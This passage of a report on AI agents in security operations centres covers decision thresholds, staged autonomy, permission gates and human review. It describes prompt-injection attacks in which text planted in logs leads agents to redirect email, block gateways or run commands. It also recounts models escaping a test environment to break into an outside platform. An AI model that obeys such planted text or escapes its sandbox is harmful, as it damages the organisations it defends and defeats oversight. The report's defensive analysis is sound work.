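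MalwareTech's point about delay after triage is more important, and a case from September 2026 supports it. Attackers used AI agents against the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit that helps get security flaws fixed. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding, and needed nine more hours to contain the attack. A faster triage agent could have saved at most 19 minutes, whereas an agent with permission to isolate the server might have saved most of a day. The institute relies on volunteers who had to assemble in person, so a company with a staffed SOC should respond faster, but it can check its own records for similar delays after detection.

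Even when breakout time is short, the worst damage may come much later. In the Sophos cases, attackers took data out of the network about 79 hours after the attack began. An hour's delay therefore often lets an attacker compromise a second machine or steal a password, but only sometimes lets them take over the whole network. Spies may stay for months, so waiting an hour for approval does little to help them.

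### The case for approval

Opponents such as Trent (2026), in *Don’t Anoint the Agents*, argue that companies let agents act before giving them an identity, limits and a named owner who is accountable for their mistakes. Trent writes that "delegating a task to an agent does not delegate the accountability", and cites advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners to start with low-risk uses and not to give agents broad access to critical systems.

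A chief information security officer told Thurner and colleagues that it was unclear whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. The officer added that customers whose data had been encrypted because of that mistake would want accountability and would not care about the technology.

Trent's evidence is weaker than the argument because the main examples are AI agents that got out of test environments and reached real systems, not security agents that misjudged an alert. The measured errors of security agents support the argument better. In Canale's tests, a recent model dismissed more than a third of attack-related alerts. Text that Tenet planted led an agent to redirect a company's email.

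An agent's authority can also grow unintentionally. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that people skip a review once because the tool has been working well, then skip it again and again, until the model is making decisions nobody meant to give it. A formal approval step does not prevent this, but a company that has never written down what its agent may decide is unlikely to notice the change.

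Some support for caution comes from companies that could profit from it. Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports a survey of 500 security professionals in which executives were 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about governing AI. Rapid7 commissioned the survey and sells a monitoring service that includes human experts, so it gains if buyers want people involved. Nationwide, a British building society, sells no such service. According to IT Brew, Nationwide's security chief told a panel in March 2026 that he wouldn't let an agent lead the defence today, but considered it his job to make that possible later.

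The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. MalwareTech opposes AI-run SOCs but wants ordinary EDR rules to isolate a machine and lock the user's account immediately, without review, when an alert type rarely gives false alarms. The Information Security Forum wants human approval by default but accepts automatic containment in the first seconds of an attack. GRC Outlook's *The AI SOC's Hardest Year* distinguishes quarantining a workstation from disabling an account that a production service depends on. Simple arithmetic can settle much of the question of which decisions are worth automating.

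### When to contain without approval

Let p be the probability that an attack is real, given everything the agent has found. Waiting for a person costs the company something if the attack is real, because the intruder keeps working. Acting immediately costs something if the activity is harmless. The agent should act alone when

p × (loss from delay) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting wrongly).

Equivalently, p must exceed the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from delay. The loss from delay includes only the extra damage done while the company waits, not the damage from the whole attack. The rule also assumes that the person who eventually decides will be right. If people sometimes reject a necessary isolation, the rule underestimates the loss from waiting.

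The table applies the rule to an ordinary laptop and a server that processes a company's payments. All the amounts are invented.

| Case | Loss from delay | Cost of acting wrongly | Act alone if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $20,000 | $500 | 2.4% |
| Laptop, with an analyst ready to answer within minutes | $2,000 | $500 | 20% |
| Payment server | $200,000 | $400,000 | 67% |
| Payment server at 3 a.m., with nobody on duty and few payments | $600,000 | $100,000 | 14% |

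The thresholds for the laptop and the payment server differ so much that a single company-wide confidence setting would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Staffing matters almost as much as which machine is involved. An agent that needs approval during office hours may reasonably act alone at night, when attackers launch most ransomware and nobody is there to approve its actions.

Even a threshold of 2.4% is hard to meet, because attacks are rare. The invented company's agent, with a miss rate of 5%, escalates about 5.7 attack-related alerts and 299 harmless ones a day, so only 1.9% of its escalations are attacks. If every alert concerned a laptop, isolating the laptop after each escalation would prevent about $114,000 of losses a day and cause about $150,000 of disruption. If the agent could rule out half of the false alarms without losing any attacks, attacks would make up 3.7% of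 escalations, and isolation would prevent more losses than the disruption it caused.

A company should therefore not treat "worth escalating" as "worth acting on". Google's example playbook doesn't distinguish between the two. The $500 figure would also be too low if the agent isolated 150 harmless laptops every day, because the help desk would fall behind and each employee would wait longer.

SecurityWeek's *Sevii Targets AI-Speed Attacks With Preemptive Autonomous Defense* describes how Sevii's agents handle a compromised laptop. They look for evidence that the alert is genuine, isolate the laptop, disable the account, end its sessions and force a password reset. They then remove the malicious programs, reconnect the laptop and monitor it. The process usually takes 2 to 15 minutes, and the article puts the average AI attack at 15 minutes. Most of the benefit comes from two early steps,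 isolating the laptop and disabling the account, so a company could let the agent take those alone and have a person approve the clean-up and reconnection.

### When to dismiss without review

For dismissals, the cost of waiting is mostly the cost of an analyst's time. Let q be the chance that an alert the agent wants to dismiss is attack-related, and r the chance that a reviewer would catch the mistake. The agent should dismiss alone when

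q × r × (loss from a miss) < cost of review.

If a review costs $15, the loss is $50,000 and the reviewer catches everything (r = 1), review is worthwhile only if q is above 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. The loss is an average over all attack-related alerts, including those that would have caused no harm or that another alert would have made up for.

At the invented company, the agent with a 5% miss rate wrongly dismisses 0.3 of about 2,695 alerts a day, so q is 0.011%. This agent passes because reviewing all its dismissals would cost about $40,000 a day and prevent only $15,000 of losses. For the agent with a 40% miss rate, q is 0.089%. It fails because the same review would prevent $120,000 of losses. The agent starts to fail at a miss rate of about 13%.

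An agent can pass the rule and still make expensive mistakes. At a 5% miss rate, missed attacks would cost the company about $5.5 million a year. Passing means only that reviewing every dismissal would cost more, at nearly $15 million.

The company can do better by applying the rule to each type of alert separately. Suppose half of the agent's misses are among the 5% of dismissals that concern suspicious sign-ins. Reviewing those 135 alerts would cost about $2,000 a day and prevent $7,500 of losses, even though reviewing every dismissal would waste money.

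The result depends on the cost and quality of the review. At $60 an hour, $15 pays for 15 minutes of an analyst's time, but the average thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey took 75 minutes. A review of that length would cost $75 and raise the threshold to 0.15%, so even the agent with a 40% miss rate would pass.

Careless reviewers have the same effect. If they caught only a quarter of the mistakes, the threshold would rise to 0.12% and the worse agent would pass again, even though it would miss just as many attacks. Passing for that reason is grounds for improving the reviews or the agent rather than giving the agent more autonomy.

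### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Both rules need probabilities, and an agent's stated confidence may not be a reliable one. Confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases where the agent says 80% turn out to be attacks, and likewise at other levels. Poor calibration matters more when the threshold for acting is high. Suppose the agent isolates the payment server whenever it reports 80%, but only half of those cases are real. Each isolation then saves an average of $100,000 and costs $200,000. The same overconfidence would do no harm on a laptop, because 50% is still far above the laptop's 2.4% threshold.

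To check the agent's calibration, a company can group its past decisions by confidence and count how many in each group involved attacks. This works for laptops, which produce many cases, but the payment server may have produced only a few. The company also needs to check labels such as "high" and "medium" this way before it can turn them into numbers. A persuasive explanation from the agent can't replace this check, because one engineer told Thurner and colleagues that models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong.

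An average can also obscure rare, very large losses. An average loss of $50,000 could mean that every missed alert costs $50,000, or that 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and one costs $50 million. The rule treats the two situations alike, but the $50 million loss might bankrupt the company. Kutscher reports that ransomware crews now attack backups, identity services and the software that runs virtual servers so that victims cannot recover. Alerts about these systems need their own rows and figures. If missing one cost $5 million on average, the threshold for q would be 0.0003%, or 1 in about 333,000. No company has enough cases to show that its agent is that reliable, so a person should review the agent's dismissals of these alerts, whatever its record.

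The security company founder interviewed by KBKast (2026) similarly treats confidence and permission as separate requirements. An agent may be almost certain that a payment server is compromised and still lack permission to isolate it.

Finally, attackers can choose the cases the agent handles worst, while the 0.011% describes its performance on past alerts. If an intruder can plant text that raises the miss rate from 5% to 30%, q rises to 0.067% and the agent fails. The company should also calculate q using the miss rate from its manipulation tests, and use the higher result for any alert that contains text from outsiders.

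Attackers can exploit the containment rule too. Someone who wants the payment server offline can try, at almost no cost, to make it look compromised so that the agent causes the $400,000 outage. The probability that such an alert is a false alarm then depends on who wants the outage, and past cases are little help in estimating that. For the same reason, an agent that reads attackers' text should not change DNS or sign-in policies on its own, even if the calculation appears to favour it.

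### Granting autonomy in stages

Companies are cautious about autonomy. In Kohgadai's survey, 13% limit AI to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it take low-risk actions automatically, 13% also allow medium-risk ones, and none give it full autonomy. Darktrace's *Chapter 3* reports that only 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently. Darktrace sells autonomous response, so it has no obvious reason to understate the figure. The gap between that 14% and the 43% in Kohgadai's survey who allow some automatic action probably comes from how each survey defined an action.

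A sensible way to extend an agent's autonomy is one type of decision at a time. For example, an agent might isolate laptops without approval, need approval to isolate servers, and only recommend changes to detection rules.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence to collect before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Decides, but nobody acts on its verdicts | It meets the decision rule on known attacks and on live alerts, with some margin |
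| Recommendation | Shows analysts its verdict; they do the work | Analysts have traced the causes of its errors, and planted text rarely changes its verdict |
| Action after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out if a person agrees | Enough proposals were right to clear the threshold, and the SOC has practised undoing the action |
| Action with a veto period | Acts after a set time unless someone objects | People look at the proposals in time, and mistakes cost no more than expected |
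| Action alone | Acts at once | It continues to pass regular checks on a sample of its decisions |

The silent trial is the simplest way to learn how an agent performs, but a company can easily choose the wrong measure. An executive at the software company Snyk told IT Brew that companies should log the agent's decisions, have people say whether they agree, and remove people from the process as agreement approaches 100%. The founder on KBKast requires an agent to consistently reach 85% agreement. But agreement can mislead just as accuracy can, so it is useful only if the company calculates it separately for attacks and harmless activity.

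For dismissals, the company needs to show that the agent's miss rate is below about 13%. If the agent misses no more than 3 of 60 distinct attacks, its true miss rate is unlikely to be that high. A larger margin is wise because the 60 attacks will not include everything an intruder might try.

Containment needs fewer cases but may take longer. If the payment server's threshold is 67%, eight correct proposals in a row are reasonable evidence that the agent exceeds it, since an agent that was right only 67% of the time would manage this about 4% of the time. But a payment server might not face eight real attacks in a decade. Simulated attacks can help if the tests also include harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as emergency maintenance. Until there is enough evidence, the decision should stay at the approval stage, and the company may gain more by making sure somebody can answer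 approval requests quickly at night.

A veto period works best for decisions that can wait. Holding a dismissed alert open for four hours, or announcing a new exception to a detection rule a day in advance, does little harm and gives people a chance to object. Waiting ten minutes before isolating a laptop gives many intruders time to move to other machines. If nobody is awake to use the veto, the decision is delayed and still gets no human review. For laptops, the company can skip the veto stage and let a person reverse the isolation afterwards.

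Demotion should be quicker and easier than promotion. Any analyst on duty should be able to return a decision to the approval stage, while promotion should need the owner's signature. Good reasons to demote an agent include:

- The supplier has changed the model, or the company has changed the agent's instructions or tools, and nobody has repeated the tests.
- A tester or a real attacker has caused the wrong decision on purpose.
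- A log source that the agent relies on has stopped arriving.
- The share of correct actions has fallen below the threshold, or the costs behind the threshold have changed.
- The decision's owner has left and nobody has replaced them.

The founder on KBKast says his system hands everything back to a person when it fails. That works only if someone is there to take over. If a company without a night shift suspends its agent at 11 p.m., alerts will go unread until morning. The company should decide beforehand which decisions the agent keeps during a suspension. Isolating laptops is a good candidate because a mistaken isolation does little harm, provided the fault doesn't affect the agent's isolation decisions. Decisions to dismiss alerts can wait until morning.

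### Who answers for an error

Each decision needs a named owner before the agent does more than recommend. The owner should be senior enough to accept the losses in the calculation, and should be accountable for granting the agent authority and for the figures used to justify it. The SOC manager is accountable for keeping the agent within its stage and for acting on signs of trouble. An analyst is accountable for an approval only if they had the time and evidence to check it. The supplier is accountable for whatever its contract covers, which should at least include warning customers before changing the model.

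Agreeing on this early matters because a shared decision can easily end up with nobody responsible for it. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less personally accountable when they make decisions with an AI system. After a serious error, people may also be tempted to blame whoever clicked "approve", even if that person had 200 other proposals to check during the same shift.

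GRC Outlook expects regulators, auditors and insurers to ask why an agent took an action, and doubts that "the model recommended it" will satisfy them. It advises keeping the inputs behind each decision so someone can replay it later. The company should also keep the probability and costs it assumed, the stage it had approved and the owner's name, because these show whether an error was an accepted risk or a failure to follow the company's rules.

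The owner should also warn employees and their managers how often a worthwhile rule will be wrong. At the laptop threshold of 2.4%, 40 of every 41 isolated laptops would be harmless. If people first learn this when their laptops go offline, they will probably demand that the SOC switch the agent off, even if it is doing what the owner approved.

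## Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

If a company decides that an agent may isolate laptops but not servers, it is safer to give the agent's account no permission to isolate servers than to write the rule into the agent's instructions. The model may misread the instructions, and an attacker's text may override them. If the account lacks permission, the EDR software will refuse the command, whatever the model has read or concluded.

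### Why limits belong outside the model

In Shah's LogJack tests, Llama 3.3 often ran planted commands even after Shah told it only to report problems. It could not have run them without permission to run commands.

Labels that tell a model which text to distrust have the same weakness. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) compares two ways of using such labels in agents that run continuously. In one, the developer tells the model to refuse any action based on untrusted text. In the other, a separate program intercepts each action, traces which text led to it, and blocks it unless a rule allows it. The paper calls the first approach insufficient, partly because in earlier research, adaptive attacks on defences inside the prompt succeeded at least 90% of the time across twelve settings. Those attacks tried to make models break their safety rules, so they are only indirect evidence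 about planted text.

A fixed list of actions also gives little assurance if the model itself enforces the list. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model chooses whether to block an address, stop a process, delete a file or do nothing, then checks that its own answer names one of these actions. Text that misled the model when it chose the action may mislead it again during the check. As described, the check also doesn't cover the target, so an order to block the company's own mail server could pass.

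O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* recommends using ordinary code to check whether a rule permits an action. Code can make this check the same way every time, whereas a second model could be misled like the first. The check is also much easier than detecting malicious instructions, which attackers can disguise in too many ways for any program to recognise them all reliably.

Limits outside the model can fail too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, describes a test in which OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, used it to escape their test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test. A company should therefore promptly patch the software that enforces its agent's limits, and run it on a machine that the agent's account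 cannot change.

### A separate identity with read-only access

The first step is to give the agent its own account. An agent that uses an employee's account gets all of that employee's permissions. For example, if a senior administrator creates an agent in Cortex AgentiX, the agent may be able to isolate machines that nobody meant it to affect.

Someone with few permissions may use an agent that has more to do what they could not do themselves, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Six agencies from five countries give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An agent that installs patches has permission to write to any file. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs.

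The agencies advise giving each agent its own cryptographic key and keeping a register of approved agents, so that other systems can refuse any agent that isn't on it. A separate identity lets an administrator restrict the agent without restricting a person, see what the agent did, and suspend it. The other limits depend on this identity, though it doesn't itself prevent wrong decisions. It takes some work to set up but adds almost no delay to each action.

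The new account should start with read-only permission. A read-only agent cannot isolate a healthy server, silence a detection rule or redirect the company's email, as the agent in the Ghostjacking demonstration did. It can still read widely, which is useful because Elastic's agents agreed with analysts far more often when they had more information.

An agent described as "read-only" can sometimes still make changes. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, can close alerts. A strictly read-only agent can only recommend dismissing an alert, but if a playbook carries out every recommendation, the agent can effectively close alerts too.

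A read-only agent can also leak data. If it can open any web address, an attacker can use planted text to tell it to open an address on the attacker's server that includes a password from the logs. The server will then record the password. To prevent this, the company can block all outgoing connections except those to a few approved services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

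Read-only access can delay containment a lot because a person has to carry it out every time. If the agent's recommendations waited as long as alerts did in Kohgadai's survey, many intruders would reach a second machine before anyone acted on them.

### Functions with checked arguments

A company that wants its agent to isolate laptops should give it a function that does only that, because a command line would let the agent do anything its account allows. The function takes one argument, the laptop's identifier in the EDR software. Before the function runs, a program outside the model, here called the gate, checks that the company's inventory lists the machine as a laptop and that the alert under investigation concerns that machine.

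The gate can also require evidence before the agent acts. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models as incident responders. Whenever the models acted, they had correctly identified the real threat, but they lacked restraint in deciding what to contain. The study also measured how often a model retrieved trusted evidence about a target before acting against it. A gate can enforce this step by blocking the agent from isolating a laptop until the agent has retrieved that laptop's EDR records.

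*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington) describes a gate called Agent-Lock. The model must write each action in a fixed format that includes the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action. Ordinary code checks this against records of the company's machines, accounts and approved changes, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Addington tested the gate with GPT-4 on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. Twenty incidents were genuine threats, 15 were unusual but harmless or low-risk events, and 15 contained planted text or forged logs that implicated the company's own machines.

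| Result | No gate | Format check only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on genuine threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action on unusual events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action on planted text or forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Checking only the format achieved little, since a harmful action can be well formed. The full gate refused 6% of valid actions and added 54 milliseconds to each decision, compared with the 2 to 5 seconds the model took.

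The zeros are limited evidence, because no failures in 15 cases is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20%. Another of Addington's results is hard to reconcile with the table. When Addington turned off the check on where the evidence came from, 8 of the 10 planted texts succeeded, compared with none when the check was on. Yet with no gate at all, the agent took a wrong action in only 22% of the runs with planted text or forged logs. The check probably helps, but these numbers don't show how much.

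The gate also has to establish the source of the evidence without relying on the model. In one of Addington's example rules, the code reads the source from the action the model wrote, so an attacker could try to make the model name a trusted source. It would be safer if the model supplied only a record number and the gate looked up the record.

Checked functions prevent the agent from taking a forbidden kind of action or acting on a forbidden target. They don't prevent it from isolating a healthy laptop or dismissing a real attack, because both are valid uses of permitted functions.

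### Short-lived credentials

An agent proves its identity with a key or token, which a thief can use until it expires. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. For example, after approving an isolation, the gate could obtain a token that is valid for five minutes and only for that command. If the gate never passes the token to the agent, planted text cannot trick the agent into revealing it.

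The gate should also check the agent's permissions before every action. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using a permission after an administrator withdraws it.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them, but they don't stop a wrong action that the gate has approved. Issuing them normally adds little delay. The greater risk is that the issuing service fails, perhaps because the intruder attacked it, and leaves the agent unable to contain anything. The SOC therefore needs another way to isolate machines.

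### Machines and accounts the agent may never touch

Some targets should be off limits to the agent, whatever the evidence. They include the servers that control sign-in, DNS servers, log collectors, backups and the network gateway, as well as the laptops and accounts of the people who respond to incidents at night. If the agent tries to disrupt one of them, the gate blocks the action and alerts a person.

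The list of protected machines prevents the most damaging containment errors, including those an attacker tries to cause, because planted text cannot change it. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the inventory as protected, so the agent cannot contain a server that somebody forgot to register. The drawback is that the agent also cannot contain an unregistered laptop that an intruder has brought into the network, so a person has to deal with it.

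The list should use machine identifiers that an intruder cannot choose. Addington gives the example of an attacker who names a malicious machine "backup-server-01" to make it look important. The list must also be up to date. Agent-Lock copies the inventory once an hour and can keep each entry for another hour, so a laptop that becomes an important server might be unprotected for almost two hours.

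If an agent can block addresses, rules that protect machines from being isolated need to cover blocking too. An agent that is forbidden to isolate the DNS server could still do much the same damage by blocking the server's address at the firewall. Agent-Lock has a rule against actions that would cut off essential logging or sign-in services, but Addington's experiments did not test that rule.

Barring the agent from acting on a machine can also protect an intruder there. Attackers often go after Active Directory early, as the Sophos cases showed, but an agent that may not touch its servers can only alert the person on call, and the response has to wait until that person acts.

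### Caps on actions per hour

An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then "make the situation worse by taking additional actions". A cap on the number of actions limits this further damage. Agent-Lock refers the decision to a person when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. That catches a burst of actions, but an agent that took three every minute could still take 180 an hour. A company therefore needs an hourly or daily cap as well.

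A cap doesn't prevent the first wrong action, and it causes no delay until the agent reaches it. But if ransomware starts on 50 laptops at once, a cap of 10 actions an hour leaves 40 laptops waiting for a person. Attackers can also use up the cap by triggering false alarms before they begin the real attack. When the agent reaches its cap, the gate should therefore alert someone who can quickly raise it.

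Caps can also limit how many alerts an agent dismisses. For example, once an agent has dismissed three alerts about the same machine in a day, the gate could send the next one to an analyst. This would help against an intruder who keeps triggering alerts that the agent misreads for the same reason. It would not stop an intruder who triggers only two alerts, and machines that often raise false alarms would create extra work for analysts.

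### Containment that expires unless renewed

Expiry is most useful for errors that nobody notices. If an agent wrongly blocks a security update server, weeks may pass before anyone finds out why the updates stopped. A block that expires after 24 hours unless an analyst renews it would limit the damage to a day. An attacker could return when a block expires, but they could also have switched addresses before then.

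Expiry is riskier for isolated laptops because automatic reconnection could let an intruder back in. It is also less necessary, since the user will probably report the problem. If isolation lasts four hours, a laptop isolated at 11 p.m. will reconnect at 3 a.m., when there may be nobody on duty. It is safer to count only staffed hours and warn an analyst before the time runs out. The agent shouldn't be able to renew or end an isolation, because an attacker who manipulated the agent could keep a healthy machine offline or reconnect an infected one.

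Expiry doesn't slow containment, but renewals take up analysts' time. Combined with an hourly cap, expiry also limits how many laptops can be offline at once. If the agent may isolate 10 laptops an hour and each isolation lasts four hours, the most that can be offline is 40. If the expiry clock stops overnight, the total can grow past 40, so the company also needs a direct limit on simultaneous isolations.

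### Separating reading from writing

The agencies recommend separate roles for agents, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In a SOC, the reader can be a language model that searches the logs and proposes a change, and the actuator can be ordinary code with permission to make the change. The agent in the Ghostjacking demonstration performed both roles.

To propose isolating a laptop, the reader fills in a short form with the function's name, the laptop's identifier and the record numbers of the evidence. The actuator sends the form through the gate's checks and isolates the laptop if the form passes. The actuator doesn't receive the log text or the reader's explanation, so an attacker's words cannot reach it directly.

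Using two models does not provide this protection if the first can send free text to the second, as Tenet's attack on Sentry showed. The form should therefore contain only identifiers and choices from fixed lists. The reader's explanation can go to the analyst and into the case record.

This separation stops planted text from creating a new kind of action, but the reader can still propose a permitted action for a bad reason. If a person has to approve the action, a misleading explanation may persuade them too. The separation adds little delay to actions that the form covers, but when an unusual problem needs an action that the form doesn't cover, the SOC has to wait for a person.

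### Nguyen's test of actuator hijacking

Xuan Dong Nguyen studied attacks in which text planted in a log leads a security agent to take a harmful action, and named them actuator hijacking. The attacker doesn't need access to the security operations center, and only has to create activity on a monitored machine that will be logged. The agent reads the logs, chooses a response and sends it to the firewall without anyone reviewing it.

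Nguyen tested eight hijacking scenarios from four categories of attack on a real detection-and-response system. Three succeeded without the defence, and none succeeded with the full defence. In one of the three, the agent caused an outage by blocking the gateway that connects the local network to others.

The defence requires every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted, parsed field. Logging software parses an entry by splitting it into named fields, such as the time, source address and user name. Suppose an attacker at 203.0.113.7 fails to sign in with a user name that contains an instruction to block 10.0.0.1, the company's gateway. The agent may block 203.0.113.7 because it is in the source-address field. It may not block 10.0.0.1, even if its reasoning leads it to that address, because the address appears only in text the attacker typed.

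The test was small and, as Nguyen acknowledges, covered one model and one deployment. Even if the defence had no effect, all three successes would fall among the undefended runs about one time in ten. No successes in eight scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of 30%.

Attackers can also influence parsed fields. Parsing identifies which field a value came from, but not whether the value is true or whether acting on it is wise. If the agent disables accounts after repeated failed sign-ins, an attacker can lock out the administrator on call by repeatedly entering that person's user name. Some web servers take the visitor's address from a part of the request that the visitor can set. An intruder can also send hostile traffic through a machine the company depends on, and that machine's address will correctly appear as the source.

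A list of protected addresses would have stopped the agent from blocking the gateway, whichever field the address came from. Neither this list nor a check on which field an argument came from would do much about a wrong dismissal. A dismissal's only argument is the alert's number, which comes from a trusted field even when planted text has misled the agent about the alert.

### A permission table for an agent that isolates laptops

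Suppose the invented company lets its agent isolate laptops but not servers, and the agent normally isolates a few laptops an hour. The table shows reasonable permissions for this agent. The numbers are examples, and each company should base its own on its busiest normal hours.

| Function | What the agent may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and EDR records | Act alone | Read-only; connections only to approved services |
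| Dismiss an alert | Act alone, on the alert under investigation | No alerts about protected machines or accounts; after three dismissals about one machine in a day, the next alert goes to an analyst |
| Isolate a laptop | Act alone, if the alert and inventory both identify it as a laptop | No protected laptops; 10 an hour and 40 at once; expires after four staffed hours unless an analyst renews it |
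| Reconnect a laptop | Propose | An analyst decides |
| Isolate a server | Propose | The person on call decides |
| Disable an account or block an address | Propose | An analyst decides; approved blocks expire after 24 hours |
| Change a detection rule or a firewall, DNS or sign-in policy | Mention it in a report | No function for making the change |
| Change or delete logs | Nothing | No function and no permission |

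Suppose the agent mistakes an administrator's script on an employee's laptop for an attack and tries to isolate the laptop. The action passes every check, and the employee loses their connection until an analyst restores it. In the earlier example, this mistake costs about $500.

Next, suppose planted text convinces the agent that the payment server has infected the laptop and must be isolated. Because the target is a server, the gate sends the proposal to the person on call. The server stays online unless that person also believes the text.

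An attacker might instead try to take as many laptops offline as possible by emailing employees a harmless file that resembles malware. If 300 employees open it, an agent without a cap could isolate 300 laptops, at a cost of about $150,000. With the caps, the agent isolates 10 in the first hour, and the gate alerts an analyst. Even if nobody responds all night, the agent stops at 40 laptops, which limits the cost to about $20,000.

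Suppose the agent dismisses an alert about a real intruder. The dismissal also passes every check, so the intruder remains on the laptop. The gate brings in an analyst only if the laptop triggers enough further alerts. The permissions therefore limit damage from wrong actions much better than damage from missed attacks.

The limits can also stop the agent from acting on a correct decision. If an intruder reaches the payment server at 3 a.m. and the person on call doesn't answer, the agent cannot isolate the server, even though acting alone was the better choice at that hour according to the earlier calculation. A company that cannot staff the on-call role might therefore let the agent isolate that one server without approval at night, but only after testing the agent as thoroughly as the stakes require.

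### What official guidance requires

None of the main guidance on AI agents binds private companies by itself, although a contract, regulator or insurer could require a company to follow it.

| Guidance | Main recommendations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies, May 2026 | Separate identities, minimum permissions, short-lived credentials, approved tools, separate reader and actuator roles, human approval for high-impact actions | Voluntary |
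| NCSC advice, August 2026 | Separate identities, short-lived credentials, connections blocked by default where possible, human oversight of higher-risk activity, a way to halt the agent immediately | Voluntary and interim; formal guidance will replace it |
| NIST control overlays | Security controls adapted for single agents and groups of agents | In development |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | A list of ten categories of attack to defend against | Voluntary |

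The joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May is the most detailed of the four and covers most of the controls in the permission table, but it sets no figures for caps or expiry times. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most security agents, since even a triage agent reads sensitive logs.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate took a more favourable view of agents, calling them a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It still recommends minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and the ability to reverse an agent's actions where necessary. Under this advice, an agent could isolate an ordinary laptop on its own, because an analyst can reverse that in minutes, but it would need approval to isolate a payment server.

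The joint guidance and O'Reilly differ on whether one model should approve another's actions. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. O'Reilly objects that planted text can mislead the second model too. A second agent may still catch mistakes that an attacker didn't cause, but it should not be able to override the gate.

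The NCSC also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and notes that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. These are reasons to enforce limits outside the model and to use more than one layer.

NIST, the US standards agency, plans to adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls for AI agents. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so the adapted controls may matter more to them than to private companies. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed no draft for single agents or for groups of agents. NIST adopted that name for the project in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

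OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, starts from the attacker's perspective. *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* applies three of OWASP's ten categories to security agents that can make changes. The gate and the separate account are meant to limit two of them, tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. The third is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. Permissions cannot prevent goal hijacking, but they determine what a hijacked agent can change.

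## Placing human review where it catches errors

Under the permission table, a person makes some decisions, such as whether to isolate a server, and the agent can dismiss most alerts alone. A reviewer can catch errors in either kind of decision, but only by disagreeing with the agent when it is wrong. How often reviewers do so depends on the kind of error and on whether they see the agent's verdict before forming their own.

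### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

The best evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. Bono, who works for Microsoft, had 167 security analysts from outside the company judge 25 such emails each, and paid them according to their speed and accuracy.

Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and knew that its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. The other 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, with the ones it called malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

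The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The explanations were plausible. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the agent's explanation of why a genuine Microsoft 365 message was harmless.

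The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The control group never saw that verdict, so its column shows how often people would have agreed anyway.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
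| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

The last row directly measures automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it was wrong. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the false verdict missed the malicious email, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group. With so few analysts, the true difference could be from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

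Analysts accepted more than half of the planted false "malicious" verdicts, apparently because the emails looked suspicious even without a verdict. The planted verdicts had no significant effect, so Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. An agent that asks to block a harmless address may still get approval if the address looks odd.

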